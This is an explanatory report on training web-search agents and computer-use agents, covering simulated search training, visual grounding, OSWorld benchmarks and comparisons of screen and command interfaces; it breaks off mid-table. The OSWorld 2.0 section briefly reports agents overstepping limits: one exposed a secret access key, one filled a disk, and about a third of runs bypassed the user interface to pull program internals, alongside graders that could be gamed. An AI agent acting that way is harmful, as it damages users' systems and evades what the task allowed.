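Search fees fell by a factor of 260 and waiting time by a factor of 233. The $17.52 covers search requests made while building the library, but not the computation for training or for the agent that writes the questions. The important result is that a much cheaper method scored no worse than live training. Its 2.8-point advantage could be luck, because two training runs with the same recipe seldom give the same score.

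The final model, DR-Tulu2-4B, started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and learned by reinforcement learning alone, without copying traces from a larger model. Each attempt could use up to 150 tool calls and a context window of 128,000 tokens. Earlier open agents trained with windows of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. According to Goodtech's *DR Tulu 2*, a French news report, the agent reads raw pages through a terminal, using commands that search a text or print its beginning.

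DR-Tulu2-4B scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, 57.8% on the financial test FinSearchComp and 39.0% on the research part of FrontierScience. It averaged 49.3 over ten tests. The best earlier open agent in the comparison, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, averaged 39.6 with 30 billion parameters and a second model to summarise pages. Qwen3.5-397B, a general model nearly 100 times the size of DR-Tulu2-4B, averaged only 0.9 points more than DR-Tulu2-4B.

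On BrowseComp alone, some larger open models from 2026 score far higher than DR-Tulu2-4B, including AREX-2 at 84.0%. DR-Tulu2-4B is therefore a poor choice for someone who needs the most accurate open agent and can run a larger one, but it is the strongest evidence so far for a training method and for what a very small model can do.

After training the model on general web search, Chen and colleagues trained it further on science and finance, and its scores also rose on tests outside those subjects. Ai2 reports that 100 questions were enough to improve the agent on a new kind of task, so an organisation with its own archive could feasibly do this sort of training.

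### Why a worse search engine made a better searcher

Although a good retriever helps an agent a lot when it answers questions, Chen and colleagues found that training with a weaker one made the agent search more persistently. That agent then scored higher on the live web than one trained with a stronger dense retriever. Goodtech identifies the local index in DR-Anything as BM25, the keyword method.

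A simple model suggests why. Suppose each new query has an independent chance $r$ of bringing up the page the agent needs. After $q$ queries, the agent has found it with probability $1-(1-r)^q$:

| Chance per query | After 2 queries | After 6 queries | Gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (strong retriever) | 96% | Almost 100% | 4 points |
| 30% (weak retriever) | 51% | 88% | 37 points |

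With the strong retriever, an agent that stops after two queries earns nearly as much reward as a persistent one, so training does little to encourage persistence. With the weak retriever, the persistent agent earns about nine times as much. It stays persistent when it moves to a live search engine, where hard questions also need many searches. Keyword search also returns poor results for vague queries, so the agent may learn to write better ones.

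*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found something similar with page reading when it trained an agent on a simulated search engine whose snippets deliberately left out details. The agent's page reads per question rose from 2.5 to 4.0, while those of an agent trained on live search fell to 1.5 because real snippets often contained enough information. The first agent scored 50.3% on WideSearch, a test of collecting complete sets of facts, and the second scored 45.6%. Both agents learned to search less, so the simulation taught the specific habit of reading more pages rather than increasing the agent's activity overall.

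A retriever can be too weak for training. If it never returns the needed page, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. Extra searches also make each answer slower and more expensive to produce.

### Simulated and live search compared

Earlier work often found that agents trained on a local library did worse on the live web. *SearchGym* (2026) compares two versions of ASearcher, an open search agent, one trained locally and the other on the live web, with four attempts per question. On GAIA, the local version scored 26.2% and the live version 38.8%, but on xbench-DeepSearch the local version was ahead. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) compares local and live training for an agent that handles images and text, using the same settings for both. Live training gave scores 1.88 points higher on average over five tests, but local training was 13.1 times as fast.

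| Source | Test | Trained locally or in simulation | Trained on live search |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SearchGym* (ASearcher) | GAIA | 26.2% | 38.8% |
| *SearchGym* (ASearcher) | xbench-DeepSearch | 43.0% | 32.0% |
| *ProMMSearchAgent* | Average of five tests | 1.88 points behind | |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | WideSearch | 50.3% | 45.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Average over three environments | 38.2% | 35.4% |

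The GAIA scores correspond to 27 and 40 correct answers out of 103, a gap of 13 questions. On xbench-DeepSearch, the local version leads by 11 questions out of 100. Because the two gaps are similar in size but opposite in direction, and both tests are small, they are weak evidence for a general rule.

Where a gap does exist, missing pages are probably the main cause. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) checked 9,000 training questions against a commonly used copy of Wikipedia and found that the evidence for 3,321 of them (37%) wasn't retrievable. The model learns nothing from most of these questions. But it sometimes answered 866 of them correctly, presumably from memory, and training then reinforced the useless searches that came before the answer. Repairing the copy of Wikipedia changed the results more than switching between training algorithms did. When every training question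 was answerable, the original and repaired copies gave nearly the same results.

DR-Anything avoids this problem because it writes each question from documents it already has. A poor retriever can help training because the model must try several queries to find a page, but a poor library harms training because no query can find a page that is missing.

The misleading pages probably matter as well. With the same questions, Chen and colleagues got better results from the library with added web pages than from a fixed one such as Wikipedia. The comparison doesn't show whether the added pages helped by supplying missing evidence, realistic distractions or both. *SearchGym*'s simulation, designed to resemble the real web closely, produced an agent that scored 42.7% on GAIA, above the live version of ASearcher. That agent also used a different training recipe, so its higher score can't be attributed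 to the library alone.

A local copy of the web gives a model little practice with changing pages, dead links and sites that block automated readers, as happened in many of MiroThinker's steps on BrowseComp. A developer can add such failures to the simulation or finish with a short period of training on the live web.

### Other recipes

Tongyi DeepResearch was trained in more stages than DR Tulu 2. Alibaba began with a general model of 30 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion are active for each token. It continued the model's pretraining on synthetic research traces, fine-tuned it on examples, and then applied reinforcement learning. The developers tested their algorithms in a simulated environment built on an offline copy of Wikipedia, which made experiments quick and repeatable, and used live search for the actual training. DR-Tulu2-4B scores slightly higher on BrowseComp than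 Tongyi DeepResearch's 43.4%, with about an eighth of the parameters, but its starting model also benefited from another year of progress.

*SearchArt* puts more effort into questions and examples. It fine-tunes the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on a strong agent's verified traces, then applies reinforcement learning. The resulting agent scored 70.1% on BrowseComp, 63.5% on BrowseComp-Plus and 52.6 on DeepResearch Bench, where 50 equals the reference reports. Because the model size and recipe both differ from those of DR Tulu 2, the 25-point difference on BrowseComp doesn't show whether imitation followed by reinforcement learning beats reinforcement learning alone.

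OpenResearcher, another open agent from 2026, relies on imitation. Its developers had a model search a fixed library with BM25 and recorded the traces, including the dead ends. NVIDIA says these traces were enough to train its Nemotron Nano 3 as a research agent without calling a web search service. This method is the easiest to set up because it needs no live reward loop. However, the trained model can learn only from searches another model thought of, and DR-Tulu2-4B outperformed OpenResearcher in Ai2's comparison despite being much smaller.

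## How agents operate a screen, and how they are tested

Unlike a search agent, which reads text without changing the web, a screen agent works on a running computer, where every click can change what the next one does.

### Screenshot in, action out

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write the screen agent's loop in much the same form as the search loop. At step $t$ the agent has the task $q$ and the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)$ of screenshots and actions. The model picks action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid q, h_t)$. The software $S$ then carries it out and returns a new state and a new screenshot:

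$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = S(s_t, a_t)$$

The new element is $s_t$, the state of the software, which is needed because the screenshot $o_t$ shows only part of it. The rest may include the clipboard's contents, unsaved changes, or a dialog box behind another window.

An action can be a click, a drag, a scroll, some text to type, a key combination or a pause. Clicks need coordinates, measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screen. Many models write their actions as Python code for pyautogui, a package that controls the mouse and keyboard, so a click looks like `pyautogui.click(1184, 212)`. Claude models call a dedicated tool instead. The run ends when the model reports that it has finished or when it reaches the step limit.

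The harness usually waits a moment after each action so that the screen can settle. The tests in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) used a 3-second wait. Claude Opus 4.7 made 318 tool calls per task in those tests, so the waits added up to about 16 minutes per task.

### Finding the right point

Visual grounding means finding the exact place on a screen that an instruction refers to. A small button covers perhaps 600 of the million pixels on a 1,000 by 1,000 screen. In 2024 models struggled to click precisely, and developers worked around this in two ways.

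One method of operating a screen was to draw numbered boxes over the buttons, links and fields in the screenshot. The model output "click 14", and the harness clicked the middle of box 14. This fails when the program that draws the boxes misses an element, and on a crowded page the boxes cover the text.

The other approach was to add a second model that only did the pointing. The main model described the target, for example "the Export button above the table", and this grounding model returned the coordinates. This helped a lot at the time. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of a set of desktop tasks in July 2025 when it did its own pointing, and 51.0% with a small grounding model called Jedi-7B. On many tasks, o3 evidently chose the right action but gave the wrong coordinates.

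Current models write the coordinates themselves, as ordinary digits. They need no special output component for this, only training on many correct examples. A program can generate these automatically by pairing screenshots with the right answers, because the software already knows the name and position of every element. Using a single model also avoids losing details when one model passes instructions to another. If a page has twelve "Edit" buttons, a separate grounding model told to click "the Edit button" can't identify the right one without knowing which row the task is about.

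Models are still getting better at finding where to click. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right element in a screenshot, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every click were that hard, Astra would get ten in a row right about 47% of the time and Sol about 7%. Real runs go better because many targets are large and the next screenshot often shows that a click missed.

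Some harnesses shrink the screenshot to save tokens, which makes pointing harder. If a harness shrinks a 1920 × 1080 screenshot to 1280 × 720, it has to multiply the model's coordinates by 1.5, so a 6-pixel error in the smaller image becomes a 9-pixel error on the screen.

### Reading the screen as text

An agent can also work from the accessibility tree made for screen readers, or from the underlying structure of a web page. An entry might read "button, Export, enabled", and the model picks the entry by name, so it doesn't have to find the button's position on the screen. However, the tree's usefulness depends on the labels that the software's developers wrote. An icon may have no label, and a chart may be a single entry with no data.

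The leading systems on Yutori's list don't use the tree. AutoGLM-OS, a small model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, scored 47.3% with the tree in August 2025, and a September version scored 48.0% without it. The model also changed between versions, so this is weak evidence about the tree, but it fits the general move towards using only screenshots.

### Batches of actions and old screenshots

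Calling the model once per click is slow, so many harnesses let the model send several actions at once. Aggarwal and Welleck's agent can send up to 16 inputs at a time, which the software carries out in order before it returns one screenshot. The model chooses the later inputs without seeing what the earlier ones did.

In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, batching cut Opus 4.7's steps per task from 318 to 161. The share of tasks it finished rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, at about the same cost. The drop in steps is too large to be chance, but the rise in finished tasks could be, because the test has only 108 tasks and a score of 18% has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

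Screenshots also fill the context. If each takes 1,500 tokens, 318 of them take 477,000. Aggarwal and Welleck's harness removes the oldest ten whenever the context holds twenty, but keeps the text of the run. Clearing ten at once also suits prompt caching, as it does with old search results. Because older screenshots are removed, the agent should write down a number as soon as it reads it.

### Filtering a table and copying one value

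Suppose a city publishes a web table of museum visitor numbers, and a user wants an agent to copy the 2025 figure for the Maritime Museum into cell B2 of a spreadsheet. The browser and the spreadsheet are side by side, and the table shows the 2024 figures. The browser window is narrow, so the year menu appears only after a click on "Filters".

| | Action | What the next screenshot should show | What can go wrong |
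|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click "Filters" | A panel with a year menu | The agent sees no year menu and concludes that the page has only 2024 |
| 2 | Click the year menu | A list of years | The panel is still opening, and the click lands on the table behind it |
| 3 | Click "2025" | 2025 in the menu | The click lands one line too low, on "2024" |
| 4 | Wait two seconds | New rows | The page is slow, and the old rows are still there |
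| 5 | Click the table's search box | A cursor in the box | The click misses the box |
| 6 | Type "Maritime" | One row, with the figure 184 320 | After a missed click, the text goes nowhere |
| 7 | Drag across the figure | The whole figure highlighted | The drag covers only "184" |
| 8 | Press Ctrl+C | No visible change | The clipboard keeps its old contents |
| 9 | Click cell B2 | A frame around B2 | The click selects B3 |
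| 10 | Press Ctrl+V | 184 320 in B2 | The agent pastes something else and doesn't look |

Most of these errors show up in the next screenshot. If "Maritime" isn't in the search box, the agent can click again. The slow page in step 4 is more dangerous because the screen looks right. The menu already shows 2025, and the table has a believable figure for the right museum, but the figure is for 2024. Accepting it is like accepting the wrong Captain Werner, whose details fitted every condition except the date. To catch this error, the agent can note the first few numbers before it changes the year and check that they have changed afterwards.

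Batching could reduce the ten screenshots to five. Steps 1 and 2 each have to run alone, because the agent can't aim at a menu item before the menu is open. Steps 3 and 4 can go together, and so can steps 5 and 6. The last four actions can form one batch, but if the drag in step 7 missed, the old clipboard contents would go into B2, and the agent wouldn't find out until the final screenshot.

Waiting doesn't help when the screen keeps changing. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a promotional pop-up drifts across a hotel booking page. The agent saw the close button, but the pop-up had moved by the time it clicked. A pop-up moving at 20 pixels a second travels 100 pixels while a model spends five seconds choosing its click.

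### Checking the machine instead of an answer

A search test compares the agent's short answer with an answer key. The museum task above produces no answer, so its test would check cell B2 of the spreadsheet afterwards. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, from 2024, made this kind of test standard. It has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, each with two scripts. The first prepares the machine, for example by opening a particular presentation. The second runs after the agent has finished and compares the relevant files or settings with the required result. Testers may leave out the eight tasks that depend on Google Drive.

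When the test came out, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed about 72%. XLANG Lab attributed the models' failures mainly to poor grounding and not knowing how the programs work.

The tasks are short. In one, the agent has to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation, and in another it has to fill the background of a picture with green. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the whole set, notes that most tasks need fewer than ten actions and only about 12% need more than 20. About 8% are deliberately impossible, and the agent passes those by reporting that they can't be done.

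Checking only the end result lets an agent take any route. Epoch AI found that a command line alone is enough for about 15% of the tasks, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%, so a high score partly reflects coding ability. The checks can also be too lenient. In one task, a user asks to zoom out a little because a spreadsheet's cells are too big, but the checking script accepts any smaller zoom level, even an unreadable 10%. Serious errors made about a tenth of the tasks invalid, and about another tenth relied on live websites that may change.

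XLANG Lab repaired many tasks in July 2025 and renamed the set OSWorld-Verified. The models in this table worked from screenshots, without the accessibility tree or a separate channel for code, and could take up to 100 steps:

| Date of result | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
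| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 80.7% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

As of August 2026, the highest score on Yutori's list is 90.2%, from Intelligence Indeed's agent, which can also run code. The step limit affects scores, as the turn limit does in search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

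Scores above 80% don't show that agents now use computers better than people do, because the 72% human score comes from students who often didn't know the programs, and it was measured before the tasks were repaired. We also can't learn much from the test about agents that score close to 90%, because so many of its tasks are doubtful.

### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0, a much harder successor to OSWorld. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original. Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original.

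In one task, the agent files an expense claim on an old company portal. It has to follow a PDF guide, match receipts in an email account with charges at a bank, and find the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should submit. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask. A language model plays the user, using only the information the test's makers gave it.

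The benchmark runs on 31 self-hosted websites, so pages don't change between tests. The final state of each task is scored against an average of 27 checkpoints. Programs do most of the checking, and a language model's judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. The developers also looked for ways an agent could earn credit without completing the task. For example, a script that checked only the stops on "the shortest walking route" would accept a driving route.

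### Partial score and full completion

With so many checkpoints, a task has two possible scores. Let $s_i$ be the share of its checkpoints, by weight, that the agent satisfies on task $i$. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the two averages over $N$ tasks as

$$\text{partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{full} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$ is 1 if the agent satisfied every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The two can be far apart. An agent that satisfies each of 27 checkpoints with an independent chance of 95% has a partial score of 95%, but it completes only $0.95^{27} \approx 25\%$ of its tasks.

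In the first results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 54.8% when partial credit counted and 20.6% without it, so it earned about 43% of the credit on average on the tasks it didn't complete. Partly completed work may be of little use, since a company can reject an expense claim over one wrong account code.

OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and reached a partial score of 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and reached 65.7%. OpenAI simulated the times. Both results cover the 82 tasks that work without internet access, and OpenAI's launch table gives no full-completion figures. These are the main results that Steel.dev has collected since, with Opus 4.8 for comparison. A dash means Steel.dev lists no figure.

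| System | Partial | Full | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic modified the tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Run by Simular, a co-author of the test |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | Offline tasks only |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | – | Offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | Offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the test |
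| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's own harness |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Run by the test's authors on the June version |

The ranking depends on the score used. Simular's agent is 6 points ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 on partial score but nearly 4 points behind on full completion. Full completion is the more useful score for someone who wants to hand over a whole job. Partial score is better for comparing models, because it shows differences between them even when they finish few tasks.

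Small gaps in the table mean little. Astra's 2.1-point lead over GPT-6.1 Sol equals fewer than two complete tasks out of 82. Test conditions also affect scores, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.7% in Snorkel's run and 65.7% on OpenAI's offline tasks. Fable 5.1 has the highest full-completion score, 41.7%, but it was tested with altered tasks and grading, which may explain part of its lead.

OpenAI has since announced newer models with better computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Anthropic has announced newer models with better vision in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the table probably understates what the best agents could do in December 2026.

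The runs are expensive. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in the paper's tests, or $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per task, or $196 per completed task. Simular reports $15.70 per task, which works out to about $56 per completed task. The user also has to check which tasks the agent completed, and for a long job this can take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Where long runs fail

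On this test, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from the first half of 2026, completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. Failures were rarely caused by an inability to click or write code. More often, the models dropped a condition from the instructions, missed a message that arrived during the run, guessed instead of asking the user, or submitted their work without checking it. They used less than 7% of their actions to notice and repair mistakes.

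Short tasks can also be hard for agents. Only 11% of the tasks that take a skilled person under half an hour were easy for them. Closing a moving pop-up or checking that a video looks right takes a person seconds, but an agent that sees only occasional still pictures does both badly.

A check of the final state also misses damage done along the way, so some tasks have separate checks for side effects. One agent published a code repository as instructed and exposed a secret access key in one of the files. Another, with about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing job and filled the disk. In about a third of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the interface a user would see, for example by taking data directly from a program's internals.

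## Text tools or a screen: the measured differences and how to choose

On OSWorld 2.0, agents that could click sometimes read a program's data directly instead. Scores from separate tests are little help to a developer deciding which of these routes to offer an agent, because BrowseComp and OSWorld use different tasks and checks. A useful comparison changes the interface but keeps the tasks and checks the same. Several groups have run such comparisons since late 2025, mostly with shopping or desktop software rather than research.

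### The same shopping jobs through four interfaces

The comparison closest to web research comes from the University of Mannheim. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated online shops with 4,421 product offers and wrote agents for 91 jobs. Some jobs asked for every offer of a named processor, others for the cheapest console that met several conditions, and others for a completed checkout. Four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4) did the jobs in four ways:

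- In page browsing, the agent opened the shops' ordinary pages, clicked links and filled in forms.
- In crawled search, a program copied and indexed all the pages beforehand. The agent queried the index and never visited the shops, and it bought things by calling a function.
- In the third setup, each shop offered its own search, cart and checkout functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to services.
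- In the fourth, called NLWeb, each shop answered questions in plain language and returned its results in a shared data format.

A job counted as complete only if the agent's list of offers was exactly right, or if the purchase went through. F1 also gave credit for partly correct lists. The last column divides the cost per job by the share of jobs completed:

| Interface | F1 | Jobs completed | Tokens per job | Cost per job | Time per job | Cost per completed job |
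|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page browsing | 0.67 | 57% | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 s | $0.91 |
| Crawled search | 0.77 | 68% | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 s | $0.15 |
| Shop functions (MCP) | 0.75 | 62% | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 s | $0.44 |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 64% | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 s | $0.16 |

Browsing cost about six times as much per completed job as crawled search. The browsing agent took 23 steps per job on average and read roughly 10,000 tokens at each step. The search agent made two to six queries, each covering all four shops. The MCP and NLWeb agents had to query each shop separately, so they needed four queries to run one search across all four.

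The browsing agent read the accessibility tree, not screenshots, because adding screenshots had lowered its scores in earlier tests. The study therefore compares two ways of working with text, and an agent that works from screenshots could do better or worse. The crawler could also copy every page of the test shops, whereas a real shop may block crawlers or change a price an hour after the crawl. None of the agents used prompt caching, so the dollar figures are probably higher than a careful developer would pay now.

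Browsing beat crawled search only on vague requests, such as one for a compact keyboard that suits remote work on a laptop, where it scored 0.63 against 0.61. That lead came entirely from Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.60 by browsing and 0.41 with search. The other three models did better with search. GPT-5, for example, scored 0.82 with search and 0.78 by browsing. Sonnet 4 usually queried the index only once or twice per job, and on the vague requests it left out 26 correct products that were already in its search results. The lead therefore looks more like a result of how Sonnet 4 used search than an advantage of browsing.

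GPT-4.1 completed all 15 purchasing jobs by browsing, at $0.27 per job, and 13 with search and purchase functions, at $0.02 per job. Fifteen jobs are too few for a difference of one or two to be meaningful. GPT-5, a newer model, completed only 10 by browsing, which suggests that the harness suited some models better than others.

These models date from 2025, and current ones handle web pages better, so the difference in accuracy has probably shrunk. The difference in cost should last longer, because an agent that opens a page, finds the search box, fills it in and reads the results takes more steps than one that sends a query.

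### The same desktop jobs by clicks and by commands

Three other comparisons give both kinds of agent the same tasks, but the tasks involve operating software, not web research. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 440 desktop tasks in 18 programs, such as naming tracks in an audio editor or drawing a diagram. Screen agents could only click, scroll and type, while command agents could only use ready-made commands for each program, from a project called CLI-Anything. Neither group could edit the files directly, which kept general coding skill out of the comparison.

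| Model | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with added commands | – | 69.3% |

The best score using a screen is 11 points higher than the best score using commands, but the two scores come from different models. The three models tested with both scored 24 to 35 points higher using the screen.

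Most of the trouble with commands came from missing or faulty ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the ready-made commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the test's checkpoints. They then had GPT-5.5 read the checking scripts and write or repair commands until every checkpoint was reachable, which raised the score to 69.3%. Developers don't have checking scripts for future tasks, so this is an upper bound on what better commands could achieve. After the repairs, the score on web tasks was still 35.3%, compared with 88.2% for GPT-5.4 using the screen, and the score on spreadsheets fell from 47.2% to 41.7%.

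Commands were faster. GPT-5.4 took 456 seconds per task on the screen, and GPT-5.5 took 188 seconds with the original commands. The commands failed more often, but dividing by the completion rates still gives about 6.5 minutes per completed task with commands, compared with about 13 minutes on the screen.

The two kinds of agents also failed for different reasons. In a sample of 80 failed runs of each kind, 94% of the command failures involved a missing command or one that didn't work properly. In about 61% of the screen failures, the agent made a mistake in carrying out a sequence of steps, and in the rest it couldn't find the right control. In one task, all the command agents drew a four-page diagram correctly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of it missing. In another, the screen agents added chapter labels to an audiobook, but the command agents couldn't because their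 commands didn't reliably create labels.

When operating a screen, GPT-5.4 still made mistakes even when told where the menus were. Zhou and colleagues added exact instructions, including menu paths, to 176 tasks. The model's completion rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, or about one task, though it finished 21% sooner.

*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) tested two coding agents, which work through a command line, on OSWorld-Verified. With GPT-5.5, the coding agent completed 54.0% of the tasks, compared with 78.7% when the same model operated the screen. With Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 49.9% and 78.0%. An audit raised the coding agents' scores to 71.8% and 68.5%. The screen scores were not audited and might also have risen, so the remaining gap of 7 to 10 points is uncertain.

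Aggarwal and Welleck found almost no gap between clicking buttons on a screen and calling functions when both gave Gemini Flash models the same operations. On tasks from four competitions, the models scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher with the screen in two and 1.2 and 4.0 points lower in the others. The tasks involved moving through 3D scenes and marking objects in scans and videos. Aggarwal and Welleck built the software themselves and put the needed controls in view, so the agent never had to search through menus the way it would in an ordinary office program. The result shows that clicking can work as well as calling functions, at least when the screen is this simple.

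### Whether to train better clickers or rebuild the software

Aggarwal and Welleck argue that screen agents, which two years ago lagged far behind agents with purpose-built functions, are closing the gap. They credit this progress to training in visual grounding, practice environments for reinforcement learning and faster interaction. They expect capable agents to do equally well through either interface, though perhaps at different speeds. If they are right, it makes little sense to build a special interface for each program that already has a graphical one.

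Yang, Fan and Huang (2026), who developed the commands that *GUI vs. CLI* tested, make the opposite case in *CLI-Anything*. They argue that a screen suits people because people see continuously and remember where things are, but it hides most of a program's state from an agent, which has to infer from pixels whether a change worked. With a command interface, the agent can ask for the current state, undo a step and export through the real program.

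Their best argument is that if a script can check a result, then in many cases a script can also build it. Spreadsheets, slide decks and diagrams are structured files that test makers already check with scripts, so Yang and colleagues see little reason to make an agent draw them with a mouse. They accept that an agent still needs the screen when a program doesn't expose its state or when the work can only be judged by how it looks.

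The disagreement arises from differences in who writes the commands and how complete they are. *GUI vs. CLI* suggests that automatically generated commands were far from complete in mid-2026, covering only 37.6% of checkpoints. Its results with repaired commands also show that complete commands bring a large benefit. A company that uses one program thousands of times a day can justify building and testing a command set, while a user who needs an unfamiliar program once is better off with a screen agent.

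Web research is an easier case because much of the interface already exists. Search engines have indexed the pages, and most pages contain text that a program can extract. The remaining problem is that this method misses part of the web.

### What search and fetch can't reach

*Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides web information into static and dynamic. Static information is there when a page loads, so a search engine or page reader can get it. Dynamic information appears only after something happens in the browser. The museum table, for example, loads with the 2024 figures and shows the 2025 figures only after the user picks that year. A simple page reader gets only the 2024 figures, so the agent may conclude that the city hasn't published the 2025 ones.

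| Where the information is | What a simple fetch returns | What usually works |
|---|---|---|
| Rows that load after a click | The page's first version, or an empty frame | A text browser that runs the page's code and can click |
| Results of a form, such as train times for one date | The blank form | Filling in the form, or a web address that includes the date |
| Pages behind a login | The login page | A connection that the user has authorised, or a browser the user has signed in to |
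| A scanned poster, a chart or a map | A file name or caption | A model that can read images |
| A desktop program | Nothing | Its commands, if it has them, and otherwise the screen |

Only the last row regularly calls for a screen agent. Reading a poster requires a model that accepts images, but the model doesn't need to operate a screen. The harness can send it the image file once and return the text, which is far cheaper than running a whole investigation through screenshots.

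It also helps to check the web address before opening a browser. Many sites put the user's choices in the address, for example as `year=2025`, so an ordinary fetch can get the right version. Others load their tables from a data service that an agent can call directly.

Site owners set some barriers deliberately. A login, a paywall or a block on automated readers may reflect what the owner allows, and a screen agent that gets past one may be breaking the site's terms.

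### A text browser that can click and type

An agent can also use a real browser that returns only text, which is a middle option between a page reader and a screen agent. Li and colleagues built one called NestBrowse, which gives the agent four tools to `search`, `visit` an address, `click` an element and `fill` in a field. In the museum example, the agent would visit the page, click "Filters", click "2025" and read the new rows as text. It never needs coordinates because each element on the page has an identifier.

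Li and colleagues note that a single web page can exceed 64,000 tokens and sometimes a million. NestBrowse therefore splits each page into segments, and a model copies out whatever is relevant to the agent's current goal. The main run receives only these extracts. Without this filtering, the average run would have passed its 128,000-token limit after about 20 tool calls, when 85% of the tasks were still unfinished.

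They tested the parts of the design on one open model, GPT-OSS-120B:

| Browser setup | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard browser tools, whole pages | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Four tools, whole pages | 55.3% | 40.0% |
| Standard browser tools, extracts only | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Four tools, extracts only | 73.8% | 71.0% |

Extracts helped more than the simpler tools did, and their quality also mattered. On 100 BrowseComp questions, the trained 30-billion-parameter agent scored 35% when it read pages itself and 24% when a 4-billion-parameter model read them for it. A small model probably leaves out details that the agent needs, as in the earlier example of the U-55 commanders' dates.

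All four setups could click, so the table doesn't show what clicking adds. The nearest evidence is a comparison with WebSailor-V2, an agent of the same size that could only search and open pages. WebSailor-V2 scored 24.4% on BrowseComp, and NestBrowse scored 31.6%. Some of that 7-point gap must come from the extracts and the training, so clicking probably helps only modestly on BrowseComp. It should help more with jobs that depend on timetables, booking calendars or public registers.

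Clicking also lets an agent use tools on web pages. In one GAIA task, the NestBrowse agent used an online calculator for arithmetic that a small model would often get wrong.

### Agents that use both

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent could switch between a visual browser, a text browser and a command line. It scored much higher on BrowseComp than the company's first deep research agent, but it also used a different model.

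Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent is a small, 27-billion-parameter model trained both to operate phones, desktops and websites and to search. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* lists its score on BrowseComp as 64.1%, compared with 61.0% for the general model of the same size and 84% to 90% for four leading closed models. Learning to operate screens evidently didn't make it worse at search, but someone who only needs research would still do much better with a frontier model.

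When the agent needs outside information, it calls a search service instead of clicking through a search engine, then returns to the screen. In one example, a user wanted the most discussed recent post about the biggest comeback in the World Cup's knockout stage. The agent found the match through text search, then opened a social media app and looked up the post. It also runs commands whenever they suit the work. Commands made up 41% of its actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55% on OSWorld 2.0.

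The Alibaba team behind Qwen-UI-Agent later measured what this mixing is worth. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGCUA*, ran eight models on the 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that need no internet access. With the screen alone, the average partial score was 45.3. When the models could also write programs that combined clicks with commands, it was 64.9, and they took 53% fewer steps. For four of the models there is also an intermediate setup, in which the model could send lists of clicks and commands but not programs:

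| Model | Screen only | Clicks and commands in lists | Full design with programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7 | 65.7 | 70.1 |
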